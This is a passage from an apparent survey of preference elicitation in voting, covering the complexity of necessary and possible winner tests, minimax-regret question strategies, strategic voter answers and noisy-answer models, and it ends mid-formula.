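For scoring rules such as Borda, the stopping test is fast because it can treat each rival and each person separately. Other rules are harder to break into separate parts, and there can be too many completions to list even when very little is missing. If 50 people have only one unranked pair each, each pair doubles the number of completions, for a total of 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion.

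Computer scientists usually count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method. coNP-complete problems are defined the same way, except that the proofs are of "no" answers.

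One completion in which an option wins proves that it can still win, and one in which it loses proves that it is not yet certain to win. A single example is therefore enough to show why a system has to keep asking, but there may be no short proof that it can stop.

### Results by rule

Xia and Conitzer worked out how hard both questions are under most common rules, with any number of options and equal votes. The rules include k-approval, which gives one point to each of a person's top k options, and veto, which gives one point to every option except the person's last. Maximin elects the option whose worst head-to-head result is best. Bucklin counts everyone's first choice, then everyone's top two, and so on, and elects the first option to appear in more than half of the lists. A voting tree, or cup, is a knockout tournament in which each match is a majority vote between two options. Instant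 runoff appears in these papers as STV, for single transferable vote.

| Rule | Is this option certain to win? | Can this option still win? |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Borda, k-approval (k at least 2) | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Maximin | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Bucklin | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Copeland | coNP-complete | NP-complete |
| Ranked pairs | coNP-complete | NP-complete |
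| Voting trees | coNP-complete | NP-complete |
| Instant runoff (STV) | coNP-complete | NP-complete |

Counting a tie as a win rarely changes these results, but it does under plurality with runoff, where the two options with the most first-place votes go to a final majority vote. Under that rule, checking whether an option is certain to win alone takes polynomial time, while checking whether it is certain to win or tie is coNP-complete.

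The problems can be hard even when people have answered almost everything. Xia and Conitzer proved that it is hard to tell whether an option can still win under Borda, even when each person's ranking has at most four unknown pairs. Dey and Misra (2016), in *On the Exact Amount of Missing Information that makes Finding Possible Winners*, found the smallest number of unknown pairs per person that makes this question hard. For Borda, maximin and Bucklin the number is two, and with only one unknown pair the question can be answered in polynomial time. For k-approval the number is four. For Copeland it is one, if a tied contest earns half a point.

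In 2005 Konczak and Lang reported that both questions can be answered in polynomial time for all scoring rules. They were right about the first, despite a mistake in their test, but Xia and Conitzer proved that the second is NP-complete for Borda and other scoring rules. Some papers from around 2005 repeat the original claim.

### Why it is hard to tell whether an option can still win

In their proof for Borda, Xia and Conitzer build an election from a puzzle known to be NP-complete. The puzzle is to choose sets from a collection of three-item sets so that every item is in exactly one chosen set.

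Suppose each of six items is an option in the election. Another option, X, is 7 points behind the leader, W, and 2 points ahead of each of the six. In each unfinished vote, W, three of the six and a filler option D occupy five neighbouring places. We know the voter ranks the three above D, but she could put W anywhere among these four options, so the order of four pairs is unknown. Each time W moves down past an option, W loses a point and that option gains one.

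For X to win outright, W must lose at least 8 points, and none of the six items can gain more than 1. W can lose at most 6 points by dropping below the six items, so it must lose at least 2 more by dropping below D in two different votes. To drop below D, W must also drop below all three items above D. So X can win only if two of the votes contain sets of three with no item in common. With six items, a computer can easily check every pair of votes. With 300 items, it would have to find 100 sets that don't overlap, and no known method is fast in every case.

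Under scoring rules, the system can still tell when to stop. Even the stricter condition, that every completion gives the same set of winners, can be checked in polynomial time. The system first looks for a necessary co-winner, an option that has the highest score in every completion. If it finds one, another option can share the win only if it can tie with that option. The ordinary test already calculates each rival's best result against it.

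The system has no fast way to find every option that can no longer win and drop it from later questions. It can still safely drop any option that one particular rival beats in every completion, as B beat C in the five-person example. This shortcut misses options that lose in every completion, but not always to the same rival.

### Asking for whole rankings or single pairs

The way a system asks its questions can affect how hard it is to compute when to stop. Walsh (2008), in *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation*, compared asking each person for a whole ranking with asking about single pairs. His main example is the cup rule with weighted votes, where some people's votes count for more than others'. With four or more options, deciding whether to stop takes polynomial time if each vote is either complete or missing, but is coNP-complete if votes can be partly known. With three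 or fewer options, it takes polynomial time in both cases.

The test is easier to compute when whole votes are missing, because if the people who haven't voted can make an option win the cup, they can do it by all submitting the same ranking, with the winner of each match above the loser. The system can therefore work through the tournament one match at a time, recording which options could win each match if all the missing votes favored them.

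When votes are only partly known, a candidate may be able to win only if people vote differently from one another. In the cup used in Walsh's proof, A plays B, the winner plays C, and the winner of that match plays D. The answers so far guarantee that A would beat C and that D would beat either A or B. So D wins unless B beats A, C beats B and C beats D, in which case C wins.

The result depends on a group of voters who have all said they prefer A to C. Walsh sets the other votes so that B beats A only if voters with at least half of the group's weight rank B above A, and C beats B only if voters with at least half of that weight rank C above B. No voter in the group can do both, because that would put C above A. C can therefore win only if the group divides into two parts of equal weight.

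If the weights are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 4, C can win, because 10 + 6 = 8 + 4 + 4. If they are 10, 10, 8, 2 and 2, they can't be split into two groups with equal sums, so D is certain to win and the system can stop asking questions. Deciding whether such a split exists is the number-partition problem, which is NP-complete. Confirming that D is certain to win means showing that no such split exists, which is coNP-complete.

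The proof depends on preferences being transitive. Walsh notes that without this requirement, predicting the winner of a cup might be easy. He also doesn't rule out hard cases when votes have equal weight. Xia and Conitzer found such cases for voting trees when the number of options can grow, with at most 16 unknown pairs per person.

### The conflicting results for Copeland

Walsh, citing Conitzer and Sandholm, reports that deciding when to stop takes polynomial time under the Copeland rule, whether voters are asked for whole rankings or single pairs. Xia and Conitzer prove that the problem is coNP-complete when votes are partly known. Conitzer and Sandholm's result probably covers only votes that are missing entirely, which would explain the difference.

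In that case a fast test is easy to construct. To see whether a rival could overtake option X, the system fills in every missing vote with the rival first and X last. This gives the rival as many pairwise wins as possible and X as few as possible. When votes are partly known, these two aims can conflict. If someone is known to prefer X to the rival, moving the rival above another option also moves X above it, and possibly above several more. Xia and Conitzer's proof relies on this conflict, so a system that asks about single pairs can't count on a fast exact test for Copeland.

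### Few options and clear majorities

When the number of options is fixed and votes are equal, both questions can be answered in polynomial time under all the rules in the table, because the system only needs to consider how many people have each ranking, not who they are. If 100 people have said nothing about three options, there are 6¹⁰⁰ completions but only about 97 million different sets of counts. With four options, there are 24 possible rankings and about 5 × 10²⁴ sets of counts for the same 100 people, so a polynomial method can still be far too slow in practice.

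Weighted votes remove this shortcut because it matters who cast each vote. Walsh cites a result that deciding when to stop under instant runoff is coNP-complete with weighted votes and as few as four options, even if the system asks only for whole rankings.

The test for a Condorcet winner takes polynomial time with any number of options, weighted or equal votes, and either question format. Copeland, ranked pairs and voting trees are harder to test, but they all elect the Condorcet winner if there is one. So once an option is certain to be the Condorcet winner, the system can stop under any of these rules without running the harder test. If no option passes the Condorcet test, the system may ask more questions than necessary, but it won't stop too early.

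### When opinions lie on a line

Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be put in an order where each person likes options less the further they are from her favourite on either side. Preferences about price or temperature are often single-peaked. With an odd number of equally weighted votes, the median person's favourite is then always the Condorcet winner. Walsh shows that, because a cup elects the Condorcet winner, deciding when to stop under the cup rule takes polynomial time when preferences are single-peaked, even with weighted votes.

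Suppose five people are deciding how much detail an AI assistant should give on a topic, from level 1 to level 5. Three of them have favourites of 1, 3 and 4. The fourth person's favourite is either 2 or 3, and the fifth person's is 3, 4 or 5. If the last two favourites are as low as possible, the five favourites are 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4. If they are as high as possible, the five are 1, 3, 3, 4 and 5. The median is 3 in both cases, so level 3 has won, and the system doesn't need anyone's full ranking.

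This works only if preferences are single-peaked in the order the system assumes. Someone might prefer both a full answer and a clear refusal to a vague answer in between. If enough people feel this way, the median may not be the Condorcet winner, and the system could stop on the wrong option. Walsh leaves open how hard the test is when preferences are known to be single-peaked but in an unknown order.

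For instant runoff with weighted votes, the test remains coNP-complete even when preferences are single-peaked and there are only three options, because the rule can eliminate the middle option in the first round. In Walsh's proof, this happens only if the remaining voters divide their weight equally between the two extremes, and deciding whether they can is again the number-partition problem.

### Opinions in several dimensions

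In the spatial model described earlier, people prefer the options closest to them. The model can have more than one dimension, and the system may know only a range for a person's position in each. Imber and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of dimensions, checking whether an option is certain to win takes polynomial time under every scoring rule.

The main reason is that each person has far fewer possible rankings. On a line, her ranking changes only when her position crosses the midpoint between two options. Ten options have 45 such midpoints, so she has at most 46 possible rankings, instead of 10! (more than three million). The system can list them all and pick the one that most helps a given rival. In d dimensions, the number of rankings grows at most in proportion to m²ᵈ, where m is the number of options, so each added dimension makes the list much longer.

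Under k-approval, telling whether an option can still win is NP-complete for partial orders but can be done in polynomial time for positions on a line. This advantage disappears in two or more dimensions if k is at least 3.

Shachnai, Shavitt and Wiese (2025), in *Finding Possible Winners in Spatial Voting with Incomplete Information*, extended the result for a line to any rule that gives points to a fixed number of top places. The Eurovision Song Contest uses such a rule, with 12 points for first place, 10 for second, and down to 1 for tenth. Their method turns the election into a scheduling problem in which each option is a time slot and each voter is a job that can start earlier or later depending on where she stands. Her job needs as many machines in each slot as the points she gives that option.

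They also give methods that work in any number of dimensions and, for a fixed number of options, run in time polynomial in the number of voters. Weighted votes again make the problem harder, and under Borda it is NP-complete with just four options on a line.

### Choosing a rule and a question format

Borda, maximin and Bucklin suit a system that collects a mixture of partial answers, because under these rules the system can always check quickly whether an option has won. With Copeland or a cup, asking for whole rankings keeps the test fast but takes more effort from each person. The alternative is to ask about pairs and rely on the Condorcet test. With instant runoff, the test can be hard to compute whether people give whole rankings or compare pairs.

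Developers who train reward models face a version of this choice. In the idealised case described earlier, reducing the votes on each pair to a majority verdict replaces Borda with Copeland, which can turn a test that runs in polynomial time into a coNP-complete one.

Restricting the form of people's answers does not always make the test much easier to compute. Shachnai and colleagues cite a finding by Chakraborty and Kolaitis that telling whether an option can still win is no easier when each person ranks only some of the options. If people instead sort all the options into ranked tiers, as in ratings with ties, the problem takes polynomial time for scoring rules with only two different scores, but can be NP-hard with three or four.

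The results differ when preferences are missing only for options added later. Xia and Conitzer report that checking whether one of the original options can still win can then be done in polynomial time for Borda and Bucklin, but is still NP-complete for maximin and Copeland.

The problem is harder for a system that has to produce a shortlist. Imber and Kimelfeld (2020) show in *Computing the Extremal Possible Ranks with Incomplete Preferences* that finding the best or worst rank an option could get is NP-hard for every scoring rule, even plurality. For a shortlist of fixed length, such as a top three, checking whether an option is certain to be included still takes polynomial time under the usual scoring rules, though the running time grows quickly with the length of the list. Under maximin, the check takes polynomial time for first place but is hard for a top two.

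The designer may also want a rule that is hard to manipulate. Walsh points out that this can conflict with wanting a fast stopping test, because manipulating the rule and testing whether to stop both involve working out what the remaining votes could achieve. If a group of voters can quickly work out how to make a given option win, a system asking for whole votes can quickly tell when to stop. The reverse is not always true. Walsh gives the example of a rule that holds one round of head-to-head contests and then a plurality vote among the survivors, which is NP-hard to manipulate even though deciding when to stop collecting whole votes takes polynomial time.

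### Why the worst case may not matter in practice

NP-completeness and coNP-completeness show only that some elections are hard, and the elections in these proofs are finely balanced. In the Borda construction, X wins only if W loses at least 8 points and no other rival gains more than 1. If X were 30 points behind, the system could rule it out immediately. The number-partition problem is hard only when the weights are very large. If they are in the tens or hundreds, a computer can solve it by listing all the totals it can reach.

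Research on manipulation gives some support for this. Walsh cites Procaccia and Rosenschein's result that scoring rules that are hard to manipulate in the worst case are easy to manipulate on average, even when elections are drawn from a distribution chosen to concentrate on hard cases. But this result concerns manipulation, and a system that asks the most informative questions might produce closer contests than average.

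Software can often also answer the harder question of whether an option can still win under a scoring rule. *Algorithmic Techniques for Necessary and Possible Winners* translates this question into an integer linear program, a standard format for optimisation software. Its experiments on real and synthetic votes suggest that the approach is practical for elections of realistic size.

The system can also set a time limit. If the test has not finished by then, the system asks another question, which may be unnecessary but can't make the system stop on the wrong option. Each new comparison reduces the number of completions left to check. Once only 20 comparisons are missing across the whole group, at most 2²⁰ completions (about a million) remain, and a computer can check them all under any rule in the table.

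## Choosing the next question and stopping at a tolerable loss

Until an option has won, a system can't use the stopping test to find the safest choice or decide what to ask next. Lu and Boutilier address both problems by measuring how far each option could fall short of the best one. The system can stop once the largest possible shortfall is small enough. Until then, it can look for the question that could reduce the shortfall most.

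### Measuring the worst case

Regret is the score a group loses by choosing one option when another would have been best. Write s(x, T) for option x's score in a completion T. Lu and Boutilier define the worst case in stages:

- The pairwise maximum regret of x against a rival w is the largest value of s(w, T) − s(x, T) in any completion T.
- The maximum regret of x is the largest of these values over all rivals, or zero if they are all negative.
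- The minimax regret is the lowest maximum regret of any option.

The robust choice is the option with the lowest maximum regret. There may be more than one.

Under the Borda rule, the calculation uses the same worst-case rankings as the stopping test, but it keeps the size of the gap. With m options, the most that one person can add to w's lead over x is:

- m − u − d − 1 if she might prefer w to x, where u options must be above w and d must be below x
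- −(b + 1) if she definitely prefers x to w, where b options must lie between them

Adding these numbers over everyone gives the pairwise maximum regret.

In the example of the five people choosing how an AI assistant should handle a sensitive request, person 5 has not yet compared A with B. The stopping test has shown that A could beat B by 2 points, which is B's regret against A. Person 4 could add 1 point to A's lead and person 5 could add 2, while the other three together subtract 1.

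| Chosen option | Regret against A | Regret against B | Regret against C | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 4 | −4 | 4 |
| B | 2 | – | −5 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 9 | – | 9 |

B is the robust choice, and the minimax regret is 2. If the group can accept a loss of 2 points, the assistant can adopt B without asking anything more.

An option has a maximum regret of zero exactly when it wins or ties for first place in every completion, because then no rival ever scores more. So a system that waits for zero regret is applying the earlier test for a necessary co-winner. When person 5 says he prefers B to A, the most he can add to A's lead over B changes from 2 to −1. The total falls to −1, and B's maximum regret is zero.

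Because of this link, regret is at least as hard to compute as the stopping test, so it is coNP-hard under rules such as Copeland and ranked pairs. For n people, Lu and Boutilier compute regret in time proportional to nm³ for scoring rules, nm⁴ for maximin and nm⁵ for Bucklin.

### When the robust choice cannot win

The robust choice may be an option that is certain to lose. Lu and Boutilier show this under 2-approval, which gives one point to each of a person's top two options. In a small version of their example, five people choose among options A to E. One person's top two are A and B, and another's are B and C. The other three have each said only that they prefer A to both B and D, and C to both B and E.

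Each of those three must rank A or C first, and none can have B in the top two. B therefore gets exactly 2 points. A and C have one point each so far, and at least one of them will get two or more from these three people, for a total of at least 3, so B always loses. But B's maximum regret is only 2, because neither A nor C can get more than 4 points. A's maximum regret is 3, because the three people might all rank C first and E second, which would leave A with 1 point and C with 4. C's is also 3, by the same reasoning with A and C swapped.

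Lu and Boutilier don't see this as a problem. For a group that insists on an option that can still win, they suggest choosing the possible winner with the lowest maximum regret. Accepting B would be natural for a group that treats points as a measure of satisfaction, but not for one that has agreed to abide by whichever option wins. Insisting on a possible winner also makes the choice harder to compute, since checking whether an option can still win under 2-approval is NP-complete.

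### The current-solution strategy

If the minimax regret is too high, the system has to ask something. Lu and Boutilier propose a method they call the current-solution strategy, which works as follows under the Borda rule:

1. Find the robust choice x and the rival w that could beat it by the most.
2. For each person, find the question that could most reduce w's lead. If the system doesn't know whether she prefers x or w, it considers asking her that. If she prefers x, it looks for an option that might turn out to lie between the two, which would increase x's advantage. If she prefers w, it looks for an option that might turn out not to lie between them, which would reduce w's advantage.
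3. Compare the best question for each person, and ask the one that could reduce w's lead the most.
4. Record the answer and everything that follows from it by transitivity. Stop if the minimax regret is now within the tolerance, and otherwise start again.

In the five-person example, x is B and w is A. Only persons 4 and 5 have gaps in their rankings. If person 4 says she prefers B to A, her largest possible contribution to A's lead falls from 1 to −1. The same answer from person 5 lowers his from 2 to −1, which is a larger drop, so the system asks person 5. If he prefers B, B has won.

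If he prefers A, B's maximum regret stays at 2 and A's falls from 4 to 2. The system then asks person 4 the same question. If she prefers A, A has won, and if she prefers B, B is certain to at least tie. So the system needs at most two of the four missing comparisons, provided the group is happy with either option in a tie.

The strategy scores each question by its most favourable answer, regardless of how likely that answer is. It also looks only one question ahead, so it may not find the shortest series of questions. But Lu and Boutilier prove that it never asks for a comparison the system already has, and that it reaches zero regret if people keep answering. The zero-regret guarantee fails if someone can't compare the two options, because regret may stay above zero without her comparison. A system that tolerates some regret may still be able to stop.

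The same approach works when each question asks someone for her next favourite option. If her list already includes both x and w, there is no point in asking her for more. If it includes neither, her next answer could be x, which was at the bottom of her ranking in the worst case. With t options already on her list, that answer would cut w's lead by m − t points.

### How many questions it saves

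Lu and Boutilier tested the strategy on real rankings, using the Borda rule. One dataset has 5,000 people's rankings of 10 kinds of sushi. The other has 3,662 complete ballots, each ranking 12 candidates, from the Dublin North constituency in Ireland's 2002 election. They compared the strategy with asking random questions and with a "volumetric" strategy, which is to ask whichever question is guaranteed to reveal the most new comparisons. When each question is about a person's next favourite, the volumetric strategy means asking everyone for their first choice, then everyone for their second, and so on.

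The table shows the average number of questions per person before regret reached zero. The last row shows how many questions an efficient sorting method needs to learn a full ranking.

| Strategy | Sushi, comparisons | Dublin, comparisons | Sushi, next favourites | Dublin, next favourites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current-solution | 11.82 | 18.57 | 3.40 | 5.47 |
| Volumetric | 20.64 | 31.82 | 4.18 | 6.91 |
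| Random | 20.63 | 31.22 | 5.50 | 8.38 |
| Full ranking | 25 | 33 | 9 | 11 |

With comparisons, the current-solution strategy asked about roughly 26% of the 45 possible pairs of sushi and 28% of the 66 possible pairs of candidates. The savings are smaller when measured against the number of comparisons needed for a full ranking, at 53% for sushi and 44% for candidates. The volumetric strategy did no better than random questions. Many of the comparisons it revealed were presumably between options with little chance of winning.

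A system that accepts some regret can stop much sooner. In the Dublin data, the current-solution strategy reduced regret to 18% of its starting value after 5.82 comparisons per person, while random questions took 24.03 and the volumetric strategy took 25.77. The remaining regret is still large, since the chosen candidate could be about two places below the best one on average, compared with 11 places in everyone's ranking before anyone has answered.

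The savings also depend on how much people agree. Lu and Boutilier simulated groups of 100 people ranking 20 options, with varying levels of agreement. The more the rankings differed, the more questions the strategy needed, and when they were almost random it needed nearly everyone's full ranking.

A similar method works for shortlists. Suppose a group wants a list of three kinds of sushi, and each person cares only about her favourite on the list. Computing regret exactly is NP-hard when the length of the list can vary, so Lu and Boutilier add one option at a time, each time choosing the option with the lowest maximum regret given the list so far. In 20 simulated groups of 100 people, this method almost always found the list with the lowest maximum regret. Regret was close to zero after about 10 comparisons per person and reached zero after about 20, compared with 25 for random questions.

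All these results come from simulations in which people answer every question accurately, according to a complete ranking. The simulations count questions but don't measure the effort of answering them. Naming a favourite among 12 candidates reveals more than comparing two, but it could well take more thought.

### Other ways to choose questions

In each round of Kalech and colleagues' method, everyone names their next favourite, which is essentially the volumetric strategy applied to that type of question. With the same type of question, the current-solution strategy needed about 19% fewer answers for sushi and 21% fewer for Dublin. But the current-solution strategy asks one person at a time and uses each answer to choose the next question. With 100 people and about 12 comparisons each, it would ask nearly 1,200 questions one after another. If people take hours to reply, asking everyone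 at once may be worth the extra answers. Kalech and colleagues also proposed a version that stops after a fixed number of rounds, but Lu and Boutilier note that it doesn't guarantee how close the result is to the best option.

Ding and Lin looked for a set of questions that would settle whether a particular option wins, whatever the answers. In the five-person example, asking persons 4 and 5 to compare A with B would settle whether B wins, if a tie counts as a win. A system could send both questions at once. However, Naamani-Dery, Obraztsova and colleagues (2019) report in *Lie on the Fly* that finding these sets is NP-hard for voting rules other than plurality.

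Pini and colleagues suggest asking only about options that can still win. This works if the rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. The Pareto rule does, but a system using the Borda rule may have to ask about an option that can no longer win. In the five-person example, C cannot win, but its position can still affect the result. Suppose person 4 ranks the options B, A, C and person 5 prefers A to B. B wins by a point if person 5 ranks C last, and ties with A if he ranks C second.

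No strategy can save many questions in every election. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2005 that, with n voters and m candidates, finding a Borda or Copeland winner takes communication proportional to nm log m in the worst case, about as much as sending every voter's full ranking.

In *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, Shah and Yu (2026) model each question as asking a voter for her next favourite. To account for the difficulty of each election, they divide the number of questions a method asks by the fewest that would have revealed the winners if someone had known in advance which questions to ask. A method's competitive ratio is the highest value of this ratio in any election.

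Under plurality, asking everyone for her favourite achieves the best possible ratio, which is 2. Even with hindsight, at least half the people have to answer, because otherwise the rest could all support another option. Under the Borda rule, repeatedly asking everyone for her next favourite can waste many questions. Suppose 101 people are ranking 20 options. Fifty rank A first and B second, another fifty rank B first and A second, and the remaining person puts A second to last and B last. After two rounds, only A and B can win, and the remaining person's ranking will decide between them. But a system that keeps questioning everyone will need 1,919 questions to reach A in her ranking.

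Shah and Yu avoid this by no longer questioning people who have already named every option that might still win. In this example, that reduces the total to 219 questions. A system that could also ask for comparisons would need even fewer, because after two rounds it could ask the last person whether she prefers A or B.

The lowest achievable ratio under the Borda rule is unknown. Shah and Yu prove that no method can get below 3, and they give one whose ratio is at most 20√m when there are m ≥ 5 options. They report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol derived the second result. Asking everyone for a full ranking has a ratio of at most m, so the 20√m guarantee is better only when there are more than 400 options.

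For any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, the worst-case ratio grows in proportion to the number of options. The proof uses elections in which nearly half the people rank the two leading options last, so a system that asks for next favourites has to go through almost all the other options before reaching those two. Such elections seem to be rare. Shah and Yu tested the method that drops people on more than 7,000 sets of real rankings for each rule. It typically asked about twice the minimum number of questions, including under two Condorcet rules, and the ratio did not clearly increase with the number of options.

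### Setting the tolerance

Under the Borda rule, a point of regret is one place in one person's ranking. Dividing the total regret by the number of people makes it easier to interpret. A regret of 2 among five people means the best option could be, on average, 0.4 places higher than the chosen one. A tolerance set per person also keeps the same meaning as the group grows.

But places in a ranking do not measure welfare. Someone may care very little whether she gets her first or second choice, and a great deal whether she gets her second or third. The number of places between two options also depends on how the designer divides up the options. Suppose someone ranks A just above B, and the designer then adds four wordings of a third option, all of which she ranks between them. The gap between A and B grows from one place to five, though her preference for A over B is no stronger.

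The same total loss can also be distributed differently across people. In a group of 100, a regret of 10 points could mean that ten people each get an option one place lower, or that one person gets her eleventh choice instead of her first. If the group considers the second case worse, it can use an egalitarian rule, which elects the option whose lowest place in anyone's ranking is highest. Lu and Boutilier also compute regret for this rule. A regret of one point then means that the chosen option's lowest place could be one position lower than necessary.

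Methods for a single person can often measure regret in utility instead. *RIGA* (2023) describes a method that keeps asking questions until the minimax regret falls below a set threshold. If the threshold is zero, it finds the person's preferred option. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) also allows stopping when further questions would be too burdensome. A threshold in utility better reflects what the person stands to lose, but the system has to assume a form for their utility function. For a group, it also needs a way to compare one person's utility with another's.

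Because rank points are a rough guide, a group should probably rule out unacceptable options first and use the tolerance only to choose among the rest. A tolerance of zero is safer when a wrong choice would be serious or hard to reverse. If a rule names a winner without giving meaningful scores, the only available regret is 0 for the winner and 1 for every other option, so an intermediate tolerance isn't useful.

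A positive tolerance also lets whoever chooses the questions influence which option wins. *Manipulative Elicitation* (2017) studies how someone could make a particular option the robust choice by deciding which comparisons to collect, even if every answer is true. In the five-person example, suppose person 4's full ranking is A, B, C and person 5's is A, C, B, so A would beat B by 8 points to 6. Someone who wants B to win could ask person 4 only about B and C, and person 5 only about A and C. B is then the robust choice, with a regret of 2, and if the tolerance is 2, the questioning can stop there. With a tolerance of zero, the choice of questions can affect only how long the questioning takes and which of several tied options the system picks. Fixing the tolerance before the questions begin would at least prevent someone from raising it once a favoured option is ahead.

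### Why people might answer strategically

When a system adapts its questions to earlier answers, people may learn which options can still win and answer strategically. Suppose person 5's ranking is A, B, C. He has told the system that he prefers A to both B and C, and he knows that only A and B can still win. The system now asks whether he prefers B or C. If he falsely says C, the system records his ranking as A, C, B, and B loses a point. If person 4's ranking is B, A, C, this turns a narrow win for B into a tie with A. Person 5 risks nothing by lying, because C can't win.

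Naamani-Dery and colleagues studied this kind of lie under the Borda rule. In their model, the system tells each person which options can still win before asking her to compare a pair. She assumes everyone else is honest. She lies only if lying might improve the result for her and could never make it worse, and she changes her ranking as little as possible.

They prove that such a lie never reverses the order of options that can still win. It works only by moving other options between them, as person 5 did with C. In this model, nobody has a reason to lie when asked to compare two options that can both still win. This is encouraging for the current-solution strategy, since the rival w can always still win and the robust choice x usually can. But the strategy also includes questions about third options, which gave person 5 his chance to lie.

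A person's earlier answers limit how they can lie, because the system would detect a contradiction. One false answer may also force them to give others later. Naamani-Dery and colleagues designed a "careful" voting centre that asks questions open to manipulation only when it has no others left. In simulations on four real datasets, people rarely had a chance to manipulate the vote, and when they did, it had little effect on the outcome. The careful centre reduced manipulation further but needed more questions to find a winner.

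These simulations cover only people who act alone and think one question ahead. A group that coordinated its answers might do more damage, and so might someone willing to risk a worse result. Keeping the list of possible winners secret would make lying harder, but people could still share information or infer part of the list from the questions. For example, someone suddenly asked to compare A and B may guess that those two are in the lead.

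Another approach is to choose a rule under which lying never helps. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives two such rules for AI systems that must make many separate decisions between pairs of actions. The paper assumes each person's utility is a weighted sum of certain features of the outcome. One rule holds a separate vote on each decision and counts only which action a person prefers, so she gains nothing by exaggerating how much she cares. The other picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences on every decision.

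Both rules have drawbacks. Separate votes don't measure how strongly people feel, so a slight preference among 51% outweighs a strong one among 49%. Choosing a person at random to decide gives everyone an equal chance, but may produce a result that nearly everyone else dislikes. Wojtowicz and colleagues also leave aside how the system learns people's preferences. If it infers some votes from others, or uses one answer to decide what to ask next, a false answer can affect more than the decision it was about, and people may benefit from answering dishonestly.

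## Stopping on probability when answers are noisy

A necessary winner is only as reliable as the answers behind it. As the five-person example showed, one mistaken answer from person 5 can make B look certain to win when A is the right choice. In a larger group, at least one mistake is almost inevitable. If 100 people make 12 comparisons each and get 2% of them wrong, there will be about 24 mistakes on average, and the chance of no mistakes is about one in 30 billion. Many of the mistakes won't affect the result, but the stopping test can't distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

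A system that allows for mistaken answers cannot be certain which option is best. It can instead estimate the probability that an option is best, or calculate a limit on the loss from choosing that option and a confidence level for that limit.

### The share of completions an option wins

The share of completions that an option wins is a step towards such a probability. *Probabilistic Possible Winner Determination* (Bachrach, Betzler and Faliszewski, 2010) studied how to compute it. Before person 5 compared A with B, B won six of the nine completions outright (67%), A won two (22%), and one was a tie.

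These shares are probabilities only if every completion is equally likely. Bachrach and colleagues call this assumption the best guess when nothing else is known, and suggest learning a better distribution from the votes already collected. In the example, the first three people all rank C last. If persons 4 and 5 also rank C last, only four completions remain, and B wins three of them, or 75%.

Counting winning completions exactly is hard even when finding one is easy. Bachrach and colleagues prove that the counting problem is #P-hard under plurality, even if each person has at most one unknown pair. (#P is the counting version of NP, for problems of counting how many solutions exist.) Their proof starts from the problem of pairing workers with jobs when each worker can do only some of them. A computer can quickly find one way to fill every job, but nobody knows a fast way to count all the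 ways. In the election they build, each winning completion corresponds to exactly one such pairing. If each vote is either complete or missing, counting takes polynomial time for plurality, veto and k-approval with a fixed k.

Sampling avoids the difficulty. The system draws completions at random, finds the winner of each, and reports the share that each option wins. To get within ε of an option's true share with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs

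r = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples, rounded up. For 95% confidence, that means 738 samples to get within 5 percentage points and 18,445 to get within 1. The number doesn't depend on how many people or options there are, and the method works with any rule whose winner a computer can find in polynomial time. But an option that wins in all 738 samples could still lose in a few percent of completions, so sampling cannot show that it is a necessary winner.

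The share also takes every recorded answer as correct. To allow for mistakes, the system needs a model of how people make them.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model, which came up earlier as a way to handle contradictory answers, turns the gap between two options' utilities, u(A) and u(B), into a probability:

P(she picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

The number β measures how closely her answers follow her utilities. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the option with the higher utility. With β = 1, she picks the better option 73% of the time if the two utilities differ by 1, 88% if they differ by 2, and only 55% if they differ by 0.2.

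Repeating a question raises the system's confidence. Suppose the gap is known to be 1, and A and B are equally likely to be the better option. Each answer in favour of A multiplies the odds on A by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. Once A is three answers ahead, the odds are about 20 to 1, a probability of 95%. A system that stops when either option is three ahead needs about six answers on average. If the gap is only 0.2, reaching the same probability requires a lead of 15, which takes about 136 answers on average. The pairs that take the most questions are therefore those where a mistake loses the least value, which is a good reason to stop when the expected loss is small rather than when the best option has been identified.

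The same reasoning applies to the certificate in the five-person example. Suppose person 5 compares A with B correctly 90% of the time, and all the other recorded answers are right. His three possible rankings start out equally likely. When he says he prefers B, the ranking B, A, C becomes 82% likely and the other two 9% each. Averaged over person 4's possible rankings, the probability that B wins outright is 91%. If the system asks person 5 again and he gives the same answer, this probability rises to 99%.

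This works only if the second answer is a fresh attempt and the mistakes are random. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) distinguish two factors in a rater's reliability, β, which they call deliberateness, and how well the rater knows the true reward, the numerical score the system is supposed to maximise. A rater with a high β and poor knowledge will give the same wrong answer every time, and asking her again will make the system more confident in it.

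### When a robot has seen enough demonstrations

People can also show a system what they want. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) presents a test that a robot can use to judge when it has seen enough demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. The Bayesian version assigns a probability to each possible reward function, so the robot can check how well its current plan would do under all the plausible ones.

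The method assumes that the reward in each situation, or state, is a weighted sum of known features, such as the type of ground the robot is on. The weights are unknown. For each reward function R, let Q(s, a) be the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. The chance that the person demonstrates action a is

P(a in state s, given R) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ e^(βQ(s, b)),

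where the sum runs over all the actions b available in that state. With two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with Q-values as the utilities.

The robot measures its loss by the normalised expected value difference, or nEVD:

nEVD = (V_best − V_robot) / (V_best − V_random)

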